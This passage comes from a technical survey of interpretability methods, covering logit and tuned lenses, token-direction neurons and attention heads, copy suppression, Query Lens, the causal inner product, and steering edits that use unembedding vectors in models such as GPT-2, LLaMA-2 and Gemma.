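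They tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt makes the model compute a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered these words less reliably than the plain logit lens, and on two of the sets it recovered almost none. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token gave no useful information. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, did best on all six. By November 2026, warnings about this limitation of the tuned lens were standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the tuned lens as a tool for finding what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

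A similar problem arises with images. *LatentLens* (2026) applied tuned lenses to language models that receive images as extra vectors among their text tokens, and counted how many of those vectors had an interpretable reading. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language and vision models, but did worse for the other three. In one of those three, it helped in the early layers, but the share of interpretable readings then fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

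The tuned lens predicts a model's output better than the logit lens does, but it can be worse for choosing which layer to intervene on. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to choose that layer in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens found the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so for only one.

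## Neurons and attention heads that write or read token directions

The logit lens and the tuned lens decode whole activations, which combine the outputs of many components. Researchers have also examined neurons and attention heads individually. A neuron always writes along the same vector, and an attention head always reads and writes through the same matrices, so researchers can compare these weights with the unembedding directions without running the model. A close match suggests that the component handles a particular token, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model depends on it.

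### Value vectors read as tokens

A layer's multilayer perceptron, also called its feed-forward layer, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a *key* $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation $x$, and a *value vector* $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i = f(k_i^\top x),$$

where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Both vectors stay the same after training, so only the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the text.

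In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) ranked the vocabulary by $u_w^\top v_i$ for individual value vectors. Adding $m_i v_i$ changes token $w$'s logit-lens score by $m_i u_w^\top v_i$ (ignoring normalisation), so the top-ranked tokens are those whose scores the neuron raises most when its coefficient $m_i$ is positive. For one value vector in GPT-2, *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea* and *soda* rank near the top.

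Graduate students looked for patterns among the top 30 tokens of ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer, counting a pattern only if it covered at least four tokens. Because people can find themes in almost any list of words, the study also tested random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the 12-layer GPT-2, 37% of the value vectors' top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for the random vectors. The students found patterns at every depth, but a theme in layer 2 doesn't show that the neuron makes the model more likely to output those words, because the ranking describes only the direct path to the output and leaves out any effects through the ten layers that follow.

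Geva and colleagues ran a causal test on the 24-layer GPT-2. They spent less than five minutes finding ten value vectors with top tokens such as *safe* and *thank*, then fixed the coefficients of those ten neurons at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. An existing method that lowers the probability of undesirable words left 37.2% of completions toxic, with a perplexity of 23.9.

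The study also tried ten value vectors sampled from those whose top tokens an automated grader rated as non-toxic. These reduced the toxic share only to 52.7%, much less than the hand-picked vectors did, so the theme of the hand-picked vectors seems to have mattered. But all ten hand-picked vectors lie between layers 14 and 23, so the experiment doesn't test the first half of the model. The model also writes these vectors itself, and later layers may have learned to respond to them in particular ways. Adding $u_{\text{thank}}$ at the same layers might not work as well.

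### Every weight matrix in token coordinates

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this approach from what neurons write to what they read, and to attention. GPT-2 has about 50,000 token directions in a space of at most 1,600 dimensions, so any key can be written as a weighted sum of them, $k = \sum_w c_w u_w$. The neuron's input is then

$$k^\top x = \sum_w c_w\,(u_w^\top x),$$

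a weighted sum of logit-lens scores. An attention head's matrices similarly become tables with a row and a column for every token.

This identity holds for any key, even a random one, so it isn't evidence that neurons work with tokens. The evidence has to be that the weights make sense in these coordinates. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace $c_w$ with the simpler $u_w^\top k$, which gives more useful lists of top tokens.

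Their results are mixed. In GPT-2 medium, only about 5% of neurons had a key and a value vector that shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. They also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews and read the changes in its weights as tokens. They often found words like *masterpiece* and *incompetence*, except in the weights that write to the residual stream (the feed-forward value vectors and the attention output weights). If fine-tuning worked by writing along token directions, such words should be easiest to find in those weights.

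A comparison between two BERT models gives better evidence that token coordinates are meaningful throughout the stack. The models started training from different random weights, so their raw coordinates are unrelated, and matching their layers by raw weights gave seemingly random pairs. In token coordinates, layers tended to match the same layer of the other model. However, the method averages over all pairs of vectors in two layers, so a faint but consistent relation to tokens would be enough to produce these matches. The relation could also be to the words a model has read rather than the words it is about to output.

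### Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, replaced human annotators with statistics. For every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models, trained from different random starting weights, they computed the cosine between its output vector and each token's unembedding direction. A neuron that affects only a few tokens should have cosines near zero with most of the vocabulary and large ones with a small group. *Kurtosis* measures how much of a distribution lies in such extremes:

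$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(c-\mu)^4]}{s^4},\qquad \text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(c-\mu)^3]}{s^3},$$

where $c$ is a cosine, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. Suppose 99.4% of a neuron's cosines follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the other 0.6%, about 300 tokens, have a cosine of 0.3. The kurtosis is then about 24 and the skew about 2.8. If those 300 cosines were −0.3, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be −2.8.

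Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew *prediction neurons*, and those with high kurtosis and negative skew *suppression neurons*. One prediction neuron raises the logits of the years from 1700 to 2050, and one suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. In all five GPT-2 models, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly became much more numerous at the very end. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding doesn't explain it.

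This revises the earlier conclusion of Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by raising tokens' scores, though they too saw strongly negative scores in the last few layers. Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set whose scores they lower. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year, for example, is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming overconfident.

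The counts by depth are based on weights alone. This hardly matters in the last layer, which is followed only by the normalisation and the unembedding. But an earlier neuron could raise the probability of years through later layers even if its own output vector has no special relation to year tokens, and these statistics would miss it. The scarcity of prediction neurons in the first half of the network therefore suggests that neurons there rarely write in token directions, but it doesn't show that they are less important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that silencing neurons that recur across separately trained models changes the output considerably, and that those in early layers appear particularly critical.

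Even in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, one neuron's output is nearly perpendicular to the unembedding directions. Its weight vector is among the longest in the model, yet it has less direct effect on the relative scores of tokens than any other neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the model's activation vector got longer, the final normalisation divided by a larger number, and all the scores moved closer together. The model became less certain, but the order of its candidate tokens stayed mostly the same.

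### An attention head that lowers a predicted word

Prediction neurons write along token directions, but the unembedding may be the only part of the model that reads their output. To show that an earlier part uses a token direction, researchers have to find one that responds to it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identifies such a part in GPT-2 small, attention head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer.

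Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict *love* again because the word has just appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends to the earlier *love*, and lowers the word's score, which makes the correct word, *war*, more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*.

An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions. It multiplies the activation at the current position (the query side) and the activation at an earlier position (the key side) by a matrix $W_{QK}$. To test whether the head looks for words that the model is predicting, the study put token $a$'s unembedding direction on the query side and a representation of token $b$ as an input word on the key side:

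$$S_{ab} = u_a^\top W_{QK}\, e_b.$$

They used the output of the first feed-forward layer for token $b$ as $e_b$, because later layers mostly use this output to identify input words. If the head reads predictions, each $u_a$ should score highest with its own token. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary, with about 50,000 possible matches for each token.

GPT-2 small uses one matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that matches any similar vectors might also pass this test. As a control, the study used the input-word representation on both sides of the comparison. Tokens then matched themselves much less well, so the head specifically pairs the prediction of a word with an earlier occurrence of that word.

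In a corresponding calculation of what the head writes, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when it attends to them. Most of the head's effect on the model's loss reaches the output directly rather than through later layers.

These calculations use idealised inputs. To see how much of the head's behaviour on real text they explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most strongly predicted, and only the part that lowers the token's score along its own unembedding direction. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

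$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}\text{ with only copy suppression kept}}{D_{KL}\text{ with the direct effect removed}}.$$

The procedure recovered 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the output to token directions gave 81.1%, and restricting only the choice of earlier tokens gave 95.2%. The same procedure also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads, which makes these figures less distinctive, although no other head scored higher.

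The 95.2% shows that most of the head's effect comes from words that the logit lens can detect, but not that the head reads only unembedding directions, because the head still computed its attention to each word from the full activation. In a stricter test, the study recomputed the head's attention to each word from only the query's component along that word's unembedding direction, which recovered 25% of the effect. Adding the directions of related words (such as *prison* for *prisons*) and fitting two correction numbers for every token raised this to 61%. So the head writes mostly along token directions, but these directions account for only part of what it reads.

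An intervention confirmed that the direction itself has an effect. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and stops just before saying whom Mary gave something to, the natural next word is *John*, and several heads in layer 9 copy that name toward the output. McDougall and colleagues took the part of one head's output that lies along *John*'s unembedding direction and added increasing amounts of it to the suppressing head's query. The suppressing head attended more and more to *John*. But the perpendicular part of the layer-9 heads' output mattered slightly more, and the researchers don't know what it represents. GPT-2 small also has backup heads that take over the copying if researchers disable the layer-9 heads. Removing *John*'s direction from the backup heads' input changed most of them very little.

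Pushing an activation toward a word already in the text should therefore make the suppressing head attend to that word and lower its score, so part of the indirect path would work against the push. A word that isn't in the text shouldn't meet this resistance, so the same dose may have different effects on the two kinds of word. But the suppressing head is only one layer above the heads that write *John*, so its behavior is little evidence about whether layers near the bottom read token directions. The query-key test also identified suppressing heads in GPT-2 medium, and the study found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

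### Features that act through later layers

If later layers convert much of what a part writes, its direct effect on token scores is a poor guide to what it does. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, therefore take the conversion into account. They study features from sparse autoencoders, each of which, like a neuron, has a key that determines when it is active and a value vector $v$ that it contributes to the activation. The logit lens scores token $w$ by $u_w^\top v$. Query Lens uses

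$$u_w^\top J v = u_w^\top v + u_w^\top R v,$$

where $J = I + R$ is the Jacobian of the later layers, so the extra term is the indirect effect. (The same lens can run backward from a feature's key to find which input words activate it.) *DV-Lens* (2026) applies a similar idea to columns of a model's own weight matrices and tests the predictions by intervention.

The logit lens can miss effects that a feature has through later layers. One feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small seems to promote words about forests in this way. Its top tokens include *resil*, *Haram* and *biologist* under the logit lens, but *forestry*, *deforestation*, *WWF* and *tree* under Query Lens.

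A coherent list could still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues checked the lists against what happened when they strengthened each feature. After 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", they recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many of them each lens had listed in its own top 25. Query Lens did better than the logit lens on all four models, but neither did well. In GPT-2 small, Query Lens averaged 15.2%, or about four of the 25 tokens, and the logit lens averaged 12.6%, or about three.

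The averages hide a strong effect of depth. For 100 features at each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, the shares of correctly listed tokens were:

| Layer | Logit lens | Query Lens, one later module at a time | Query Lens, all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The middle column includes the direct path and each later module's response to the feature, but not what further modules do with that response. At layer 7, the logit lens correctly lists about one token for every four features. At layer 22 it does best, and including indirect effects makes the predictions slightly worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the Jacobian varies from text to text and indirect effects are small near the top layers. The variation is much larger in lower layers. At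 layer 7 it accounts for 89% of the mean squared length of the vector $Jv$, so even a correct average is a poor guide to what the feature does in a particular sentence.

The evidence on whether a learned correction helps is mixed. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding with the raw unembedding is about 5–8% accurate in middle layers, while a learned linear lens reaches 30–36%. But Lee and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the effects of features slightly worse than the logit lens in all four models they compared. They suggest that a map fitted to whole activations doesn't transfer well to a single feature. The two papers also measure different things, since a lens can decode activations well without predicting what an edit will do.

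Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace. For each pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a rank-64 matrix that predicts the later layer's response from a feature's value vector. These matrices captured 57% of the squared length of the responses to new features, although they read only 64 of the model's 768 dimensions, which gives the idea some support. The main evidence is that matrices for the same later layer overlapped far more than matrices for different ones (0.57 against 0.15). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overlap compares the matrices' column spaces, which contain the responses. It shows that each layer writes its responses in a characteristic subspace. Comparing the row spaces would test whether each layer also reads from one.

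Features that act directly on token scores also seem to be a minority. *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) analyzed sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models using only weights, and found that about a quarter of them directly predict output tokens. The other features may still affect the model's output, but their unembedding scores don't reliably show how.

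## Turning a word into an edit: a theory of the last layer and two tests in the middle

To push a model toward a word, a researcher first has to turn the word into a vector. The word's unembedding direction $u_w$, which the model uses to score the word, is an obvious choice but not necessarily a good vector to add. The rows of the unembedding matrix point in partly similar directions, so adding one of them also raises the scores of other words.

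### Three candidate vectors

Suppose a model has two dimensions and two tokens, with rows

$$u_A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_B = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. A unit edit along $u_A$ at the last layer raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.8. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the edit raises A's score by only 0.2 relative to B's.

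The *pseudoinverse* of the unembedding matrix gives a different vector for each word. The unembedding matrix $U$ turns a vector into a list of scores, and its pseudoinverse turns a list of scores back into a vector. The pseudoinverse's column for token $w$, written $p_w$, is the vector it produces from a list with 1 for $w$ and 0 for every other token. In the example, $p_A = (1, -1.33)$, which has a dot product of 1 with $u_A$ and 0 with $u_B$.

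| Unit edit along | A's score | B's score | A's gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_A$ | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| $p_A$ | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| $u_A - u_B$ | +0.32 | −0.32 | +0.63 |

At the same length, $p_A$ raises A's score less than $u_A$ does but widens the gap between A and B three times as much. The difference between the two rows widens the gap slightly more than $p_A$ does, because it lowers B's score.

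Some researchers instead rescale the row by the covariance of all the rows. With $V$ tokens whose average row is $\bar u$, the covariance is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v (u_v-\bar u)(u_v-\bar u)^\top,$$

and the rescaled row is $\Sigma^{-1}u_w$. (With only two tokens $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so this needs a larger vocabulary.) The pseudoinverse column has almost the same form, $p_w = (U^\top U)^{-1}u_w$, as long as the rows span the whole space. If the rows average to zero, then $U^\top U = V\Sigma$ and the two vectors point the same way. If the rows are also spread equally in all directions, both point along $u_w$ and the choice doesn't matter.

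When the rows are not spread equally, each vector minimizes a different quantity. Among all edits that raise $w$'s score by 1, the one along $u_w$ is the shortest, and the one along $p_w$ has the smallest sum of squared score changes across the vocabulary. The covariance works best with differences between words. Among edits that widen the gap between two words by a given amount, the one along $\Sigma^{-1}(u_1-u_0)$ minimizes the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary. A shift shared by all tokens affects neither this variance nor the model's probabilities.

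A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so adding $p_w$ raises $w$'s own score by less than 1. The average increase over the vocabulary is exactly $d/V$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V$ is the number of tokens. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens, that is 0.128. For a token with this average value, the typical change in another token's score is only about 0.002, so the edit still affects $w$ far more than a typical other token.

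Dar and colleagues chose the plain rows over the pseudoinverse because they wanted readable lists, and the top entries of a pseudoinverse projection represented the original vector poorly. That reason has little bearing on which vector to add to an activation.

### One vector to measure a concept and another to change it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) developed a theory of this choice for concepts. They define a concept as something that can vary by itself, such as whether a word is male or female. They represent it by the direction that the differences between paired words have in common, so $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ and $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ should both be roughly parallel to one vector $g$.

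Let $\lambda$ be the vector that the unembedding matrix receives at the top of the model. The formula for the model's probabilities then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = (u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})^\top \lambda.$$

If the difference is parallel to $g$, the dot product $g^\top\lambda$ measures how strongly the model predicts a female next word, so $g$ is the right vector for measuring the concept.

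Changing the concept requires a vector $m$ that raises $g^\top\lambda$ and leaves alone every other concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts *causally separable*. Gender and a switch from English to French are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist, but a switch from English to French and one from English to Russian are not. If $g_Z$ is the direction of a separable concept $Z$, the two requirements are

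$$g^\top m > 0,\qquad g_Z^\top m = 0.$$

Adding $g$ meets these conditions only if $g$ is at right angles to every such $g_Z$, which language model training doesn't guarantee. If we multiply every unembedding row by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final vector by the inverse of $A^\top$, the angles between rows can change but all the probabilities stay the same. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles.

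The *causal inner product* measures angles so that separable concepts are at right angles. It replaces the ordinary dot product $g^\top g_Z$ with $g^\top M g_Z$ for a suitable matrix $M$, and the vector that changes a concept is then $m = Mg$. To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that the value of a random vocabulary word on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. For instance, knowing that a random word is French helps little in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1 for convenience, which gives $M = \Sigma^{-1}$.

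The vector that changes a concept is therefore the rescaled difference $\Sigma^{-1}g$. Under the change of coordinates above, which multiplies the rows by $A$, this vector changes exactly as $\lambda$ does, so the edit still has the same effect on the output. An edit along the raw difference $g$ would have a different effect.

In practice, the ordinary dot product often does nearly as well. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to gradient descent, the training procedure, which can favour solutions where independent concepts are almost at right angles even though the loss doesn't require it.

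### The LLaMA-2 experiments

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, capital letters and translations between languages. For each concept, they compared each word pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs, using 100,000 random word pairs as a control. The real pairs lined up with their concept's direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the one linking a thing to its parts, such as *bus* and *seats*. The directions could also be used to measure concepts in text. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, while the unrelated male-to-female direction didn't.

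Under the causal inner product, most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a follow-up, points out that this is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because rescaling by the covariance makes almost all directions nearly perpendicular. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although they should be opposites. The same happened with nonsense categories (one contained *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*), and even with a random matrix in place of the trained one. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. The critique doesn't explain why pairs of words for the same concept line up, and this alignment seems to be better evidence for the theory.

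For the editing test, Park and colleagues used 15 openings after which LLaMA-2 predicts *king*, such as "Long live the". They added $\alpha\Sigma^{-1}g$ to the final vector $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female edit made *queen* more likely relative to *king* without changing the relative probability of *King* and *king*. The lower-to-upper-case edit made *King* more likely relative to *king* without changing the relative probability of *queen* and *king*. The French-to-Spanish edit changed neither relative probability. After "Long live the", the male-to-female edit made *queen* the most likely next word and moved *king* out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest male-to-female edit put *woman* first and *queen* second.

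Much of this result is arithmetic, because the edit comes after all of the model's layers. It changes the log-ratio by

$$\Delta\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \alpha\,(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}g,$$

which doesn't depend on the text. For the log-ratios, the 15 openings are really one observation. The experiment does test a property of the unembedding matrix, namely that the rows for *King* and *king* differ in a direction that the gender edit leaves alone.

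It is also unclear how much the rescaling contributed. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were already nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product, so editing them along the raw difference should also have had few side effects. The rescaling did help with some concepts, such as the change from common to rare synonyms. It should matter more in Google's Gemma-2B, where the ordinary dot product failed to separate the concepts but the causal one succeeded.

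Log-ratios can also hide side effects. In a later paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park et al., 2026), the same three authors and Todd Nief object that the ratio of two words can move as intended while a third word takes most of the probability. In one example, the text ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and Gemma-3-4B predicts a verb like *maintain*. When they added the concept's direction to the final vector to get *maintains* instead, a large share of the probability went to the word *to* along the way.

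Their alternative, *dual steering*, moves $\lambda$ in many small steps. Each step $\Delta\lambda$ solves

$$\operatorname{Cov}[u \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the direction that measures the concept, $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and the covariance weights each row by its token's current probability. This resembles the rescaling by $\Sigma$, except that $\Sigma$ counts all tokens equally and this covariance counts mainly the plausible ones. The best edit therefore depends on the text. When the model is nearly certain of its next word, the covariance is close to singular, so they add a small multiple of the identity matrix before solving.

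In Gemma and in an image model, dual steering kept unrelated probabilities steadier than simple addition did. But simple addition often worked well when the added vector was the difference between the average final vectors for two sets of texts. Such a vector is already a difference between two values of $\lambda$, so adding it to $\lambda$ makes sense without rescaling.

### Why the theory stops at the last layer

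In all of these experiments, $\lambda$ is the vector at the last token after the last layer, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states explicitly. Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they didn't address intermediate layers, and the 2026 paper leaves them to future research. Later work still applies the causal inner product to unembedding rows. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how much the directions for different concepts overlap.

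The theory depends on the last layer because only there are the log-ratios exactly linear in the vector. Further down, a small edit $d$ reaches the top as about $Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. For the edit to arrive as $\Sigma^{-1}g$, it would have to start as

$$d = J^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}g,$$

assuming that $J$ has an inverse and leaving the final normalisation aside. The same formula comes from repeating the whole recipe with the carried-back directions $J^\top u_w$ in place of the rows, since their covariance is $J^\top\Sigma J$. So the theory does extend to earlier layers for small edits, but with corrected directions. Adding the uncorrected $\Sigma^{-1}g$ at layer 10 is justified only if $J$ is close to a multiple of the identity.

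The theory also covers only concepts that single tokens can express. LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so the word has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that it isn't clear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness with pairs of tokens.

### Lenses as editing tools

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, edited intermediate layers with vectors from the unembedding matrix and compared the results with those of other methods. They treated each method of reading activations as an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into a list of scores $z$, and added a decoder that turns an edited list back into an activation. For the logit lens, the encoder is the unembedding matrix and the decoder is its pseudoinverse. For the tuned lens, the decoder is the pseudoinverse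 of the unembedding matrix combined with the lens's learned matrix. Both methods therefore derive their edits from token vectors, although the tuned lens also applies a correction learned from activations.

To promote a word $w$, they raised its score to $\alpha$ times the highest score in the list and decoded the result. For the logit lens this gives

$$x' = x_{\text{rec}} + \big(\alpha \max_v z_v - z_w\big)\,p_w,$$

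where $x_{\text{rec}}$ is the activation that comes out when nobody edits the list. The edit is thus a push along the pseudoinverse column, plus whatever error the decoding introduces.

The other methods take their directions from activations. Sparse autoencoders already have decoders, and Bhalla and colleagues looked for features whose labels matched their topics. They used 200 pairs of sentences to train linear probes and to compute steering vectors as differences of means. For Gemma-2-2B they included ReFT-r1, a dictionary of directions that other researchers had trained with labelled data. As a baseline, they made no edit and asked the model to talk about the topic.

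Bhalla and colleagues edited layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and also tested Llama-3-8B. The ten topics were easily detected words or names, such as *coffee*, *yoga* and *San Francisco*. The 210 prompts were open-ended ("In ten years, I hope to have accomplished"), so that almost any topic could fit. An edit succeeded if the word appeared in the 30 tokens the model generated. A Llama model rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. They measured the size of each edit, or its dose, as $\lVert x'-x\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$.

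The logit lens and tuned lens generally had the highest success rates at any given edit size, and only ReFT-r1 on Gemma matched or beat them. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The comparison also controls for edit size, since edits of the same size along other directions succeeded less often. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' results to mislabelled features (a feature labelled as coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans) and the probes' results to accidental patterns in the training sentences, although every probe had classified its sentences perfectly.

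The lens edits reduced coherence more per unit of dose than the other methods' edits did, and even the smallest ones reduced it noticeably. At a given success rate, though, the lens edits left the text more coherent. While the text stayed within one point of the model's normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, more often than the autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. Prompting did better than all of these methods on the models that could follow instructions.

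The range of doses that work can be narrow. In one example from Gemma-2-2B, a dose of 0.6 produced a plausible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, and in another a dose of 0.7 produced a song title followed by *Yoga* over and over. These doses overstate the push because they include decoding error. Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank approximation of the pseudoinverse, and in Gemma that error alone was 0.52 of the activation's length. If the error and the push were at right angles, a total of 0.6 would leave only about 0.3 for the push.

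Their settings for $\alpha$ fit the arithmetic of the pseudoinverse. They write that any $\alpha$ above 1 makes the chosen word dominant, which is true of the edited list. After decoding, however, the word's own score rises by only about $d/V$ of the requested amount, so $\alpha$ should need to exceed roughly $V/d$. That threshold is 65 for GPT-2 small, where they used values of 50 to 130; 111 for Gemma-2-2B, where they used 100 to 230; and 8 for Llama-2-7B, where they used 0.5 to 19.

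This benchmark shows that vectors from the unembedding matrix are effective when written into a model's middle layers. But its success measure favours the lenses, because it counts appearances of the word whose score they raise. The direct path alone could produce a success, and the endless repetition of one word under strong edits looks like an effect of that path. The only possible sign in these results that later layers did more with *yoga* than carry it to the output is that moderate edits led to sensible sentences about it.

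Edits at other depths in GPT-2 small fit this reading. With $\alpha$ held constant, the lenses' success rose steeply toward the last layers, as expected if fewer remaining layers means less interference. Success with autoencoders and probes hardly depended on the layer. But with a much larger $\alpha$, the lenses and steering vectors almost always succeeded at every layer, so in this small model a large enough edit seems to work at any depth. How success varies with depth is uncertain, because edits with the same $\alpha$ may not be equally strong at every layer and only three of the topics were available at all layers.

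Bhalla and colleagues also found that the edit directions from autoencoders were somewhat similar to those from probes and steering vectors but nearly perpendicular to those from the lenses, even when all the edits succeeded. They suggest that the activation-derived methods detect words already in the context, whereas the lenses detect the word the model is about to produce. The pseudoinverse may also contribute. It stretches the directions in which the unembedding rows vary least, so $p_w$ can be perpendicular to a steering vector when $u_w$ isn't.

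They then tested three broader features. For religious and gendered language, they pushed along the directions of ten tokens at once, such as *Christ*, *Allah* and *holy*. They couldn't do this to make the model write in French, because no short list of tokens covers the language. Prompting again generally worked best, and no editing method was reliable across features and models.

### English words in other kinds of input

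A stronger test is to push along one word's direction and look for a different word in the output, which the direct path alone wouldn't favour. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran several such experiments in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that a language model represents text, code, images and sounds with the same meaning in similar ways in its middle layers, and that in a model trained mostly on English these representations lie close to English words. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, for example, the logit lens ranked the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31.

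To check that the model depends on this shared space, they edited it with English words while the model processed something else. The five experiments differ in where the edit vector came from:

| Input | Source of the edit vector | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | activations | 17 | small shifts in sentiment |
| Sums | activations | 25 or 30 | over 90% changed as predicted |
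| Python code | unembedding matrix | 17 | up to 67% changed as predicted |
| Animal sounds | unembedding matrix | 13 | moderate shift in answers |
| Coloured images | unembedding matrix | from a chosen layer on | over 80% at the best layer |

The experiments on languages and sums therefore don't test unembedding directions. In the language experiment, Wu and colleagues ran the model on *Good* and on *Bad*, took the difference between the activations, and added five times that difference while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. The effects in Llama-3 are tiny, although they call the steering consistently successful. The English vector raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 for Spanish and from 0.178 to 0.179 for Chinese, and the standard deviation between runs was at least 0.022. The clearest effect was in Llama-2, where the reversed vector lowered the Spanish score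 from 0.144 to 0.097.

The result for sums is much larger but harder to interpret. After the plus sign in "4=1+", the model should write 3. Wu and colleagues added a vector for *two* minus *three*, computed from activations on sums written out in English. At the best strength, the model wrote 2 and then "+1", which kept the sum correct, in more than 90% of 846 cases. They take the extra "+1" as a sign that the edit had changed the model's reasoning, but the model can also work out from the text "4=1+2" alone that 1 is missing. The edits were also late, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2 and layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.

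For code, they used Python's `range` function, which takes either an end point alone or a start and an end. In 159 places where a program gave only the end, they added a multiple of $u_{\text{start}} - u_{\text{end}}$ at the opening bracket in layer 17 of Llama-2. In up to 67% of cases, the model then wrote a 0 and a comma before the end point. Along the direct path this vector promotes the word *start*, not the number 0, so later layers seem to have converted the word into the number. But Wu and colleagues don't report a control with a random vector or an unrelated pair of words. Since 0 is a very common first argument (Llama-3 tended to write it without any edit), a general disturbance might produce some of the same changes.

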